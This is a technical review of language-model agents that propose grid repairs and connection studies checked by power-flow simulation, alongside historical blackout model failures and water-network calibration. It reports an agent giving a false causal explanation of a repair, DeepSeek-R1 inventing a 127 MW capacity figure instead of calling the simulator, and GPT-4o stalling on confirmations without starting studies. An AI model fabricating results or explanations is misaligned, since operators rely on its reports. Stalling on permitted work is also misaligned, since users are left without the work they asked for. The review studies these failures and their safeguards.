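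*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* also gave the cases to a language model that had to propose one repair without simulating anything. It repaired three cases and left 475 violations. That is strong evidence that the loop helps, but GridDebugAgent could both simulate its repairs and try again, and the experiment doesn't show how much each ability contributed. GridDebugAgent's 44% also isn't comparable with Grid-Agent's 100%, because the cases, models and permitted actions all differ.

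The developers counted a repair as successful only if a new power-flow calculation found no violations, regardless of what the agent reported. This check catches false claims of success but not false explanations. In their worked example, the agent disconnects a line, finds two buses at 1.07 and 1.09 times nominal voltage, lowers the generators' voltage settings and reports that the outage caused the high voltages. Elsewhere in the paper, a 14-bus test network has the same voltages at the same two buses with every line in service. If both examples use that network, as the matching numbers suggest, the outage did not cause the high voltages. An operator who believed the agent's explanation might expect reconnecting the line to fix them.

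Like Grid-Agent's validator, GridDebugAgent's success test checks only the current state of the network. Even when the original problem is a line outage, the test does not check whether the repaired grid would survive another one.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent with a wider range of checks. The agent handles connection studies, in which a utility works out whether its grid can take a new power plant or large customer at a given bus. The language model reads the request and calls the simulators, while fixed rules determine whether the project passes.

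The first step is a power flow of the intact grid, with the usual limits on voltages and line loadings. The second is an N-1 check, with looser emergency limits of 0.90 to 1.10 for voltage and 110% for line loading. By default, a project fails the N-1 check only if it causes new failures. Plan A would pass, because all three line losses already caused overloads without it. An optional stricter setting also rejects projects that make existing failures noticeably worse.

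Plants that connect through power electronics, such as solar farms and batteries, can go through two more stages. One simulates a short circuit near the plant and the grid's response over the next ten seconds, and passes the plant if the generators' angles end no more than a full turn apart. The other divides the grid's short-circuit strength at the plant's bus by the plant's size and requires a ratio of at least 3, although the stage is named after detailed simulation of fast electrical transients. Shamseldein calls both rough screens that cannot replace a utility's own dynamic studies, which cover questions such as how fast the voltage recovers and how low the frequency dips.

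The tests measured the language model more than the checks. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent chose the right tool in 42 of 50 test conversations. It passed 49 of 56 in a second set, and 55 of the same 56 in a separate run. GPT-4o scored zero on eight complete requests because it kept asking for confirmation and never started the study. None of these scores measures how often the agent approves a project that it should reject. Measuring that would require a comparison with a utility's own studies of large, realistic grids, which Shamseldein says has not happened yet.

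His most instructive finding is a failure during development. Someone asked how much load a certain bus could take, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without calling the simulator, which was working and gave a limit of 3.9 MW. Shamseldein then added a rule that sends such questions straight to the simulator before the model sees them, and a scan that attaches a warning to answers containing numbers that don't come from a calculation. In a later test with eight capacity questions, both of the models he tried used the simulator even with these defences switched off, so the test could not show whether the defences work. The rule is still justified, because some proposals will skip the simulation check if the system that makes them also decides whether to run it.

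### Trying an action on a forecast

In the tests above, the network does not change between simulation and execution. It can change in Grid2Op, the open-source environment that the French transmission operator RTE developed for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Its "simulate" function applies a proposed action to a copy of the current grid and replaces present demand and generation with a forecast for the next time step, typically five minutes ahead. It then runs a power flow and returns the predicted line loadings. This does not change the benchmark's own grid, so an agent can try several actions and discard them.

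To commit to an action, the agent calls another function, "step". The environment then uses the scenario's actual demand and generation, which differ from the forecast. Attacks and unplanned outages that the simulation could not predict can also occur at this stage.

An error in the demand forecast is a small example of the sim-to-real gap. Suppose Plan B passes on the three-bus grid with a forecast of 150 MW, but demand turns out to be 155 MW. With all lines in service, line 1–3 carries 63 MW instead of 60 MW, and the difference goes unnoticed. If line 1–2 fails, line 1–3 carries 95 MW and overloads, so Plan B's result was a false pass.

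Grid2Op leaves out most of the mismatch between simulation and reality that an operator faces, because its simulated copy of the grid is exact apart from the forecast and any surprise outages. Competition scores do not isolate the effect of forecast errors, because an attack or a poor decision can also end an agent's run. Researchers could measure that effect by recording the predicted and actual loading of each line after every action, since `simulate` and `step` return results in the same format.

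### Advice that has passed through a twin

eGridGPT, a project of the American government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), puts the simulation between a language model and a human operator. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, set out the sequence. The operator asks a question while live measurements, the state estimate and the latest failure analysis stream in. The language model drafts recommendations, which stay hidden at first. A digital twin simulates them and passes on only the workable ones. The operator can then add complications, such as a communications failure that interrupts the data, and the twin runs those too. A second filter removes anything that could cause a major disruption, and the operator decides among the rest.

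The design keeps a person at the end of the process because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions. Operators must also document and justify their decisions, and a record of the simulation would help them do so.

Hiding the rejected drafts saves a busy operator time, but an operator who sees only the drafts that passed cannot notice when the twin has wrongly rejected a good plan. They also cannot tell what proportion of the model's proposals are harmful, and how far a pass can be trusted depends on that proportion. Choi and colleagues propose logs that trace each action to its source. If those logs include the rejected drafts, an engineer could work out the proportion afterwards.

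The 2024 report does not test the full sequence, so it gives no figure for how often the twin catches a bad recommendation. Its one result is for a preparatory task, matching the different names that control rooms and planning departments often use for the same substation. Staff can spend weeks on this, and a language model did it in about a minute. When the team used the matches to update a planning model and simulated a past event, the flow on a major route and the frequency were close to those from the control room's own model. This helps in building an accurate copy, since a wrong match would put a measurement on the wrong equipment, but it is not evidence that the advice is safe.

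A later presentation, Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, lists a fully automated combination of eGridGPT and the twin as the next step, so it did not yet exist. The presentation also shows SEA-IT, an alarm assistant for control rooms that may receive a thousand alarms an hour. In the example, SEA-IT reads the alarms, suggests three actions and asks the operator for a yes or no to each. Two of the actions, restarting a data link and rerunning the power flow, don't change the grid. The third changes generator output and is the only one that needs a simulation check first, but the operator answers it with the same yes or no.

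Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, describes the alarm tool as software that runs on a utility's own computers, and lists obstacles to wider use. Confidentiality agreements cover grid data, so developers have little to train on. Utilities avoid cloud services because of security rules. An AI may also encounter extreme conditions that its training never covered, which is when an operator would most want help.

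### What control rooms use in 2026

Grid-Agent, GridDebugAgent and Grid-Mind are research prototypes, and the published tests of all three used standard model networks. eGridGPT is a decision-support project, and so is GridMind, which Argonne National Laboratory describes as a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with Shamseldein's Grid-Mind.)

Much of the other American work is at the stage of evaluation or funding. In July 2026, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, or PNNL (2026), announced a partnership with Amazon to evaluate AI tools for grid emergencies. According to the announcement on AZoM, the tests will take place in the laboratory's operations centre, and the tools should give people the information they need to decide. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the Department of Energy announced 278 research projects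 the same month, including one at EPRI on AI agents for distribution grids. The notice for a 2026 workshop, DISTRIBUTECH's *Control Room of the Future*, describes an envisioned shared test bed where utilities could try such tools.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from OATI, a company that sells software to grid operators, reports on a 2026 conference panel that included California's grid operator. It mentions three deployments moving from pilot to production. That would mean staff use the tools in daily work, but not necessarily that the tools can operate a breaker. The two European switching tools from the first section, one on trial and one in use, only recommend plans.

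None of the national laboratories reports a language-model system that changes a live grid without a person's approval. Utilities do not publish everything they run, so such a system may still exist. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* states that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault requires opening switches, so if AI does this unaided, it already acts on live grids. But RAND names no operator or product as an example, and automatic switching that follows fixed rules has isolated faults for years without machine learning.

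Utilities' everyday uses of AI are more modest. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that they use it to rank maintenance work and forecast demand, and that uneven results and poor auditability limit broader use. An expert she quotes doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without that record, an operator who finds that an approved action caused harm cannot tell whether the proposal, the copy of the grid or the simulator was at fault.

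Data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, an engineer at PNNL, argues in the Amazon announcement that operators need AI because people cannot work at that speed. But he also wants a person to make the final decision, which limits the tool to that person's speed. Its advice can help an operator prepare for a sudden swing in demand or recover from one. Any response during the swing has to be automatic, so the simulation check must be run beforehand, on conditions that someone has to predict.

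## Where grid models missed what the grid did

A power flow calculation describes the grid once it has settled after an action. While it settles, generators swing against one another, controllers react to the swings, and relays disconnect equipment within milliseconds. Any of these can cause a blackout even if every flow and voltage in the calculated end state is within limits.

### Following the grid through time

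Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, pictures the generators of a grid as balls joined by elastic strings. Cut one ball loose and the rest start to bounce. On a real grid, the heavy rotors speed up and slow down slightly, and power surges back and forth between regions. A small swing changes with time t roughly as

A × e^(σt) × cos(ωt),

where A is its initial size and ω sets how fast it repeats. If σ is negative, the swings die away. If it is positive, they grow until something trips. Engineers usually quote the damping ratio,

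ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²),

which is positive when the swings shrink. At 8%, each swing is about 40% smaller than the last. At −8%, it is about two thirds larger.

The power flow equations do not determine the damping ratio ζ, because they leave out what it depends on, such as the stabilisers that many generators have to damp the swings. Two grids can have identical flows and voltages even when only one is stable.

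Controllers can also cause oscillations. Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through inverters, which are software-controlled devices that produce alternating current. According to Bialek, operators of grids with many inverters have seen a new type of oscillation over the past ten years or so, sometimes with no apparent cause. One appeared and disappeared in northern Scotland in 2021 without explanation.

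If protection equipment disconnects a power plant after a voltage spike lasting a few milliseconds, the grid never reaches the calculated condition, because the calculation was based on the plant still running.

A dynamic simulation calculates how the grid changes over time. The usual kind assumes that voltage and current remain smooth waves at about 50 or 60 hertz, and it recalculates their size and timing every few milliseconds. An electromagnetic-transient simulation calculates the full shape of each wave, separately for each of the grid's three phases, so it can represent distortion within a single cycle.

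| | Power flow | Dynamic simulation | Electromagnetic-transient simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | None | A few milliseconds | Typically 1 to 50 microseconds |
| Usual extent | Whole grid | Whole grid | One plant or region |
| Computing cost | Low | Moderate | High |
| What it can show | Settled flows and voltages | Swings between generators, changes in voltage and frequency over seconds | Distorted waves, fast inverter controls, trips within one cycle |

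The difference in computing time comes mainly from the time step. Simulating twenty seconds of grid behaviour takes 4,000 steps of 5 milliseconds but 2 million steps of 10 microseconds, and each shorter step requires solving more equations. An operator with hundreds of failure cases to check before a switching action can run them all as power flows, but can seldom run more than a few as electromagnetic-transient simulations. The most detailed simulations also need an accurate copy of each inverter's control software, which manufacturers often keep confidential.

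### The model that stayed stable in 1996

On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke into four parts and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes how engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a large transmission operator in the Pacific Northwest, simulated the event.

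Two major lines were already out of service when, at 15:42, a third line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other routes, loading some smaller lines to 115% of their ratings, and voltages fell. A power flow could have shown events up to this point. About five minutes later, two of the smaller lines tripped, and faulty protection began to shut down thirteen generators at the McNary power station. The flow to California started to swing. The swings stayed the same size at first, then grew, and the lines to California tripped 75 seconds after the first McNary generator.

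The BPA engineers started their simulation from measured conditions and entered the actual sequence of trips, so only the grid's response was left to predict. But with the standard data that western utilities supplied for planning and operating studies, the simulated grid remained stable. Its swings died away, its voltages did not decay, and its frequency fell only 60% as far as the real grid's had.

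In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of the consultancy Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1%. The recordings show −7.6% just before the break-up. According to the model, each swing should have been about 40% smaller than the last, but it was about 60% larger.

Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation matched what the grid did. The standard data modeled the long direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles as holding its power constant. The real line has four converters with different controls, and its power began to swing too as the voltage fell. A detailed model of those controls reproduced the swings.

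The second change added the automatic system that raises generation to restore frequency and scheduled exchanges. Dynamic simulations usually omit it because it works slowly, but on that afternoon it increased output at the wrong end of the grid and put more stress on the lines. The third change removed the standard model's assumption that large steam power stations would raise their output when the frequency dipped. Many don't do so for minutes, and this change brought the simulated frequency close to the recorded one. The fourth change represented the voltage controls at dams on the lower Columbia River, which had limited the reactive power the generators supplied.

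After all this, the simulated swings still died away too quickly. The remaining error was in how the model represented customers' demand. The standard data assumed that current stays constant when voltage falls, so a dip in voltage would reduce demand and relieve the grid. But it was a hot Saturday, and much of the demand came from air conditioners and irrigation pumps, whose motors draw nearly the same power when voltage falls. With motors in the model, damping just before the break-up was −6.4%, reasonably close to the recorded value.

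John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote in another printed comment that a working group had reported nearly all of these faults years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the group's recommendations had been "approved, but not implemented".

Even with a correct model, not every kind of check would have caught the growing swings of 1996. Grid-Mind's ten-second dynamic screen would have covered only two or three swings, before they began to grow, so the grid would probably have passed.

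### Solar plants and data centres that disconnect themselves

The 1996 errors mostly involved equipment that engineers understood but had modelled badly, whereas the behaviour of inverters surprised them. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused several short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, 1,178 MW of solar generation stopped, although the lines to the solar plants were intact.

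NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, traced about 700 MW of the loss to an error in measuring frequency. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave for an instant. Some inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from the distorted wave and tripped at once, while the real frequency stayed close to 60. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters designed to stop delivering power while the voltage is low. Planners' models generally contained neither behaviour, so a simulation of the same short circuit would have shown the solar plants still running.

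The inverters' manufacturer added a delay before the frequency trip. When another fire caused short circuits in the region in October 2017, no inverter tripped on a false frequency reading. About 900 MW of solar generation still stopped, partly because inverters tripped on voltage spikes shorter than one cycle.

The pattern continued near Odessa, Texas, where a short circuit at a gas-fired power station on 9 May 2021 led to the loss of 1,112 MW of solar generation, some of it 200 miles away. The largest single cause was that inverters lost track of the timing of the grid's wave, which accounted for 389 MW. On 4 June 2022, a similar fault in the same area reduced solar generation by 1,711 MW and output from conventional power stations by 844 MW.

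An ordinary dynamic simulation cannot reproduce most of these trips, however carefully engineers tune it, because it replaces the distorted wave with a smooth one. An electromagnetic-transient simulation can reproduce them, but only if it includes the control software and protection settings the plant actually uses.

Customers' equipment can disconnect too. On 10 July 2024, a failed surge arrester caused a lasting short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, where data centres are concentrated. The line's breakers opened and automatically reclosed several times, as they should in case a fault is temporary. This led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each caused a brief dip in voltage, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid. According to NERC's review, operators had not anticipated the loss.

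Many data centres have backup power supplies that take over during a voltage dip and then return to the grid. The loss at the Virginia sites occurred because some of these supplies also counted the dips and, after three within a minute, stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. Standard load models can simulate electronic equipment disconnecting below a chosen voltage, but they do not count dips. A check that simulates one short circuit at a time would miss the loss even with the correct voltage threshold.

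Too little demand can endanger a grid, though this danger is less familiar than too little generation. When 1,500 MW of demand was lost, frequency and voltage both rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. The grid stayed in service. If an AI had proposed a switching action that relied on that demand to hold voltages down, the simulation would have shown the demand staying connected.

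### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds. The collapse shows how a grid can be in danger even while it meets its voltage limits, but there is little evidence that a simulation misled anyone. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of experts to investigate. The simplified diagram of causes in the panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), does not include a faulty simulation.

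Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), states that, according to the final report, every analysis showed the grid meeting the regulatory security criteria. Red Eléctrica is an interested party, as are Iberdrola and Endesa, the power companies that sponsored EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). That review confirms that planning for voltage and oscillations includes day-ahead and real-time simulations, and adds that these depend on accurate models and timely reassessment. One generator became unavailable the evening before the incident, and nobody replaced it. The number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of the year to that point.

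The trouble began with two oscillations. Bialek attributes the first, a 0.63-hertz oscillation at 12:03, to the controls of a single renewable plant. The second, at 12:19, was a familiar one of about 0.2 hertz, in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators responded by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage.

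All three measures raised the voltage. A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current. In an invented but realistic example, a line carrying 600 MW might produce 60 megavars and consume 68. At 300 MW, it would consume only 17 and add the other 43 to the grid. Reconnecting lines and cutting exports both reduce the flow on the lines already in service, so those lines add reactive power to the grid across a wide area.

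ENTSO-E's briefing says the measures were part of an agreed French and Spanish procedure and damped the oscillations, and that voltages were still within the operating range afterwards. EPRI, which is more critical, estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and reports that voltages in several places had entered the emergency range that morning.

By 12:32 the voltages were below 420 kilovolts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Then about 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced their output. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. As output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW over the next two seconds. With each loss, less reactive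 power was absorbed and the voltage rose for the remaining plants. Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19.

Several kinds of equipment did not behave as a modeller would assume from the rules. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, a few of them with no time delay. Several conventional power stations supplied the required voltage support less than 75% of the time. Small rooftop solar systems, which operators could not monitor, also tripped as the voltage rose. pv magazine reports that operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

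Even a check that perfectly predicted the resulting voltages would have approved the damping measures, because the real voltages settled below both Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts and the 420 allowed in most of Europe. To find the danger posed by the next disturbance, the check would have had to simulate a sudden drop in renewable output, using the plants' real protection settings and the real performance of the power stations that were supposed to hold the voltage down.

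Some of this was foreseeable without a detailed simulation. According to slides from the Energy Policy Research Group (2026), the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected", and the response was slow partly because staff had to switch reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

Operators can also switch equipment faster than control-room software can check the effects. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. It notes that the usual software for checking the grid's condition runs every 5 or 10 minutes, or on request. The public reports do not document which of these tools Red Eléctrica had or how they performed.

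Time thresholds can also hide a fast event. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reposts a passage from the final report, according to which the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying incidents counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, and the earlier oscillations had not met any of its criteria either. The scale classifies events afterwards, but acceptance criteria with the same delay would not have flagged this overvoltage.

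The investigators' own simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes another result, that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines. Neither account gives a figure for how closely the simulated voltages matched the recorded ones, nor does ENTSO-E's briefing.

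Incomplete and imprecise data limited how good the match could be. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the investigators' warning that some plant owners had no fault recordings, that clocks were not accurate enough to fix the order of events, and that some trips may be missing from the sequence. The conclusion about inertia is fairly safe, since it held even with large changes to the assumed value. A claim about exactly how many megavars would have prevented the blackout would depend much more on the missing details.

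### Correcting models with recordings

After 1996, western utilities temporarily used the BPA engineers' corrections in their operating studies. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the western reliability council then required performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results in its models. Comparing models with actual performance has become a formal requirement elsewhere too.

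*Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how to check a grid model against a real event. Engineers choose a recorded disturbance, build a power flow for the moments just before it, simulate the disturbance and compare the result with the recording. The paper recommends doing this periodically, because new kinds of demand and generation change the grid, and small errors in many component models add up.

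The recordings come mainly from phasor measurement units, which report the size and timing of the voltage wave tens of times a second, using clocks synchronised across the grid. They are well suited to finding the errors of 1996, since a four-second swing produces over a hundred readings, but they cannot show what an inverter did within one cycle. For that, engineers need fast recordings of the wave itself, made at the plant, which some Spanish owners could not provide.

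Demand remains the hardest part of the grid to model. According to slides published by NASPI (2013), a North American forum on grid measurement, engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events, but the models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail". A utility can't test every air conditioner in a city and record its settings, as it can with a generator, and the mix of devices running changes with the weather and the hour.

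A model can also match a recorded event for the wrong reasons. Engineers at Powertech Labs reproduced the growing swings of 1996 too, but without modeling motors or including the detailed model of the direct-current line. They mainly assumed that more of the demand draws the same power when the voltage falls. Kosterev and colleagues objected that this ignored what customers were actually using, and that a good fit for one condition may fail for others.

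The two teams agreed on what happened but differed on what would have prevented it. Kosterev and colleagues found that extra capacitors on the lines and at two substations would have kept the grid together. Powertech argued that the grid would have become unstable even with much healthier voltages. In its model, adding capacitors at one of those substations improved the damping only from −3.2% to −2.7%, while adjusting the stabilisers at three power stations in southern California removed the growing swings. The teams did not test identical equipment, and both wanted better-tuned stabilisers. Still, if an AI had proposed switching in capacitors that afternoon, the proposal might have passed in one model and failed in the other, although both models had matched the same blackout.

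### Actions and equipment without precedent

The disagreement matters most for the unfamiliar switching plans that a search tends to propose. A new combination of line openings and substation splits changes which generators swing against each other and how strongly. A model that matched every past event may still be wrong about the new plan, because those events never tested the part of the model that the new plan depends on.

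One remedy is to run the action through several models that all fit the recordings but vary uncertain quantities, such as the share of motors in demand, and to accept it only if it passes in all of them. This would have exposed the disagreement about the capacitors, but it also rejects more actions that are actually safe. Western utilities made a similar tradeoff in the summer of 1997, when they lowered a transfer limit by 150 MW because of doubts about the model of the direct-current line.

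Operators can also measure stability on the live system. Hauer's comment lists the damping of the main western oscillation on the day of the 1996 blackout. It was 8.4% at 10:52, when engineers briefly connected a large resistor as a test, 3.7% after a line tripped at 14:52, and negative by the time the McNary generators were tripping. The recordings contained a warning almost an hour before the break-up, while the standard model still predicted a well-damped grid. BPA later began a project to let operators send a small test signal through the direct-current line and measure damping from the grid's response.

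Such a measurement requires no assumptions about motors or controllers, so it works in a configuration that nobody has used before. But operators can measure a new configuration only after they have adopted it. If they can make the change in stages, they can measure after each stage and turn back if the damping falls. The measurement also does not reveal thresholds the grid has not yet reached. A small test signal would not have shown the voltage at which the Spanish plants would disconnect.

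New equipment needs its own tests before connection. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a laboratory attaches an inverter's real controller to a simulated grid and subjects it to distorted waves and repeated dips. The results may not hold after a software update, and the laboratory seldom has the hundreds of neighbouring controllers that the tested one will interact with. Bialek writes that engineers do not yet understand well how grids with many interacting inverters behave.

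Smaller, similar events often precede an unprecedented blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the Iberian event the first of its kind, but EPRI describes frequent disconnections caused by high voltage in Spain before it. Each one showed the voltage at which a plant actually tripped. The investigators now recommend examining every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. Engineers could then correct the settings in the simulator or at the plant before many plants trip together.

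Recordings of small events help only if those events trigger the equipment behaviour that matters later. A data centre that had ridden through one or two voltage dips, and returned to the grid each time, would have looked reliable in every recording, because the counter in its backup supply acted only on the third dip within a minute. To include that counter in a simulator, engineers would have had to ask the owner how the equipment worked.

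## Checking pump, valve and heating changes in water and municipal systems

Most of a water utility's equipment lies under the streets, where the utility cannot see it, and changes slowly with age. Iron pipes corrode, deposits build up inside them, and small leaks run for years unnoticed. Before a simulator can check a pump schedule, someone has to enter values for the corrosion, deposits and leaks.

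### What a hydraulic simulator computes

Much of the research on AI for water networks uses EPANET, a simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It represents a network as nodes joined by links. The nodes are storage tanks, large sources such as lakes, and junctions where customers draw water. The links are pipes, pumps and valves.

Engineers measure the energy of water as "head", the height in metres to which it would rise in an open vertical pipe. The head at a tap minus the tap's elevation gives the pressure in metres, and ten metres is about one bar. Water flows from higher head to lower and loses head to friction on the way.

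As EPANET's *The Network Model*, a chapter of the user manual, explains, the program solves two sets of equations together. At every junction, the water flowing in must equal the water flowing out plus what customers take. Along every pipe, the head loss is

h = A × q^B,

where q is the flow and A is a resistance that depends on the pipe's length, diameter and roughness. In the Hazen-Williams formula, the most common choice in the United States, B is 1.852, so doubling the flow multiplies the loss by 3.6. A pump adds head, but less of it the more water it delivers.

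The equations are nonlinear, so the solver corrects a guess repeatedly, as in a power flow calculation. When the network balances, the program advances the simulated time, typically by an hour, calculates the new tank levels from the flows it found, and solves again. It takes a shorter step if a tank fills or empties or a control rule switches a pump.

EPANET can also follow parcels of water through the pipes in steps of minutes. The water's age is the time since it entered the network. Chlorine decays at a rate proportional to how much is left, so with a decay rate of 0.5 per day, water that starts with 0.6 milligrams per litre has 0.36 after one day and 0.22 after two. Keeping a tank full protects the pressure, but the water in it gets older.

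### One pump schedule, two pipes

In an invented town, a pump lifts 300 cubic metres of water an hour into a tank, and a main about three kilometres long and 30 centimetres wide carries it to a district. The district uses 100 cubic metres an hour from 22:00 to 06:00 and 250 the rest of the day. Electricity costs most between 06:00 and 14:00, so an AI proposes to switch the pump off for those eight hours and run it for the other sixteen.

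The tank has a floor area of 500 square metres, so adding or removing 500 cubic metres of water changes its level by one metre. The level starts at 2.8 m at 22:00. The tank gains 200 cubic metres an hour overnight and reaches its maximum level of 6 m at 06:00. With the pump off, the level falls to 2 m by 14:00. In the afternoon the pump supplies slightly more water than is used, and the level returns to 2.8 m by 22:00, so the cycle can repeat.

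The bottom of the tank is 33 m above the customers' taps. The model uses a Hazen-Williams roughness coefficient, C, of 130 for the main and calculates a head loss of 10 m at the daytime flow. At 14:00 the water in the tank is 2 m deep, so its surface is 35 m above the taps and the pressure at the taps is 25 m. The schedule passes because the utility requires at least 20 m of pressure and a tank level of at least 1 m.

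But 130 is a value for new cast iron. A higher C means a smoother pipe, and A is proportional to C^(−1.852). If corrosion has reduced the coefficient to 100, the loss at the same flow is

10 × (130 / 100)^1.852 = 16.3 m,

and the pressure at 14:00 is 18.7 m. The schedule is a false pass.

| Time | Tank level (m) | Flow in the main (m³ per hour) | Pressure if C = 130 (m) | Pressure if C = 100 (m) |
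|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00, after demand falls | 2.8 | 100 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| 06:00, after demand rises | 6.0 | 250 | 29.0 | 22.7 |
| 14:00 | 2.0 | 250 | 25.0 | **18.7** |
| 22:00, before demand falls | 2.8 | 250 | 25.8 | **19.5** |

*Bold marks a pressure below the 20 m minimum.*

With the rough pipe, stopping the pump causes harm only after a delay. The pressure is acceptable from 06:00 until about 11:30, then remains too low until demand drops at 22:00. Someone who watched only the first hour of the new schedule would not have seen the problem.

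The old schedule may also have hidden the error. If operators used to keep the tank above 4 m, even the rough pipe would have delivered more than 20 m, and customers would have had no reason to complain. Deposits also narrow a pipe, and the formula is most sensitive to diameter. A 5% reduction in diameter increases head loss by about 28%.

The roughness is one reason to question this pass. Another is that the check simulated no failures, so it resembles a grid check without the N-1 step. If the pump fails to restart at 14:00, the tank reaches its minimum two hours later. Software that reads only the pressures could also overlook a warning. According to EPANET's manual, the program shuts a simulated pump off if the network needs more head than the pump can produce, and extrapolates the pump's curve if the network needs more flow than the pump's maximum. It issues a warning in both cases, which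 an automatic check should treat as a failure until an engineer has looked at it.

### Calibration with few sensors

Engineers calibrate a model by adjusting its uncertain values until its results match measurements. Suppose the district in the example has one pressure sensor, which shows 32.8 m just after 22:00, when the model predicts 34.0 m. A rough pipe with a C of 100, carrying 100 cubic metres an hour, would explain the difference. So would a smooth pipe with a C of 130, carrying 130 cubic metres an hour because of a leak of 30 at its far end. The head loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of flow to C.

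The two explanations fit the reading equally well but lead to different predictions for the schedule. With the rough pipe, the pressure at 14:00 is 18.7 m and the schedule fails, while with the leak it is 21.7 m and the schedule passes, although the tank ends up only 4 cm above its minimum. A wrong assumption about customers' night-time water use would also fit the reading. A flow meter on the main would distinguish the rough pipe from the leak. So would a second pressure reading in the daytime, when the head loss would be 16.3 m with the rough pipe and 12.3 m with the leak.

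Real networks have thousands of pipes and few meters. *Enhancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Calibration of Drinking Water Distribution Networks* (2024) uses a real Belgian network with 4,158 pipes and 5,197 points of demand. The study had measurements from 42 of those points and 8 of those pipes, and set aside 3 points and 2 pipes to test the calibration. Engineers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that all pipes of the same age and material have the same roughness, but that assumption may not hold.

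Measurements are most useful for estimating pipe roughness when a lot of water is flowing, so engineers sometimes open fire hydrants to force a high flow. *Efficient Numerical Calibration of Water Delivery Network Using Short-Burst Hydrant Trials* (2024) reports an average pressure error of 0.102 m before calibration and 0.094 m at best afterwards. It compares this with errors of 0.28 m, 0.9 m and about 1 m elsewhere, and with one study that described 3.5 m as highly accurate. However, a model of that network could come close to the readings without having the right roughness, because even a hydrant releasing 10 cubic metres an hour lowered the pressure at the sensors by less than a metre. Similarly, in the invented town, the wrong coefficient causes an error of 1.1 m at night but 6.3 m by day.

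A low calibration error is therefore a reason to trust a pass only if the measurements include flows like those the new action would cause. If they don't, an operator can require the action to pass in both the rough-pipe model and the leak model, as with grid models that fit the same recordings.

Simulating a whole day adds further errors. WaterWorld's *Understanding Calibration of Water Distribution Models* lists inaccurate sensors, wrong pump speeds and wrong tank levels among the causes, and notes that calibration is harder when a model simulates the network over time. A small error in demand accumulates in the simulated tank level. According to *How accurate is a hydraulic model* (2012), the overall accuracy of these widely used models is often unknown, even though utilities already record data that could test them.

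### A twin in daily use

Valencia, in Spain, has one of the longest-running digital twins of a water network. *Digital Twins for Water Distribution Networks* (Conejos, 2024) describes the model, which covers a network serving 1.7 million people. It receives data from 430 pressure sensors and 200 flow meters, forecasts the next 24 hours and lets staff test actions under past, present or future conditions. Conejos ran the network's control for 15 years and now manages digital twins at the company Idrica. Conejos Fuertes, Martínez Alzamora and colleagues wrote in *Building and exploiting a Digital Twin for the management of drinking water* (2020) that water companies were only starting to exploit such twins.

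Xylem, which sells the software, gives the Valencia model's errors as below 2% for pressure and 4% for flow. At a pressure of 25 m, 2% is half a metre, so a twin this accurate would expose the false pass in the invented town if it had a sensor in the district. How useful these figures are for a simulation check depends on whether they cover unusual operation as well as ordinary days. The Valencia twin also has 10,000 "virtual sensors", which are values calculated for places without a meter, so nobody can compare them with a reading.

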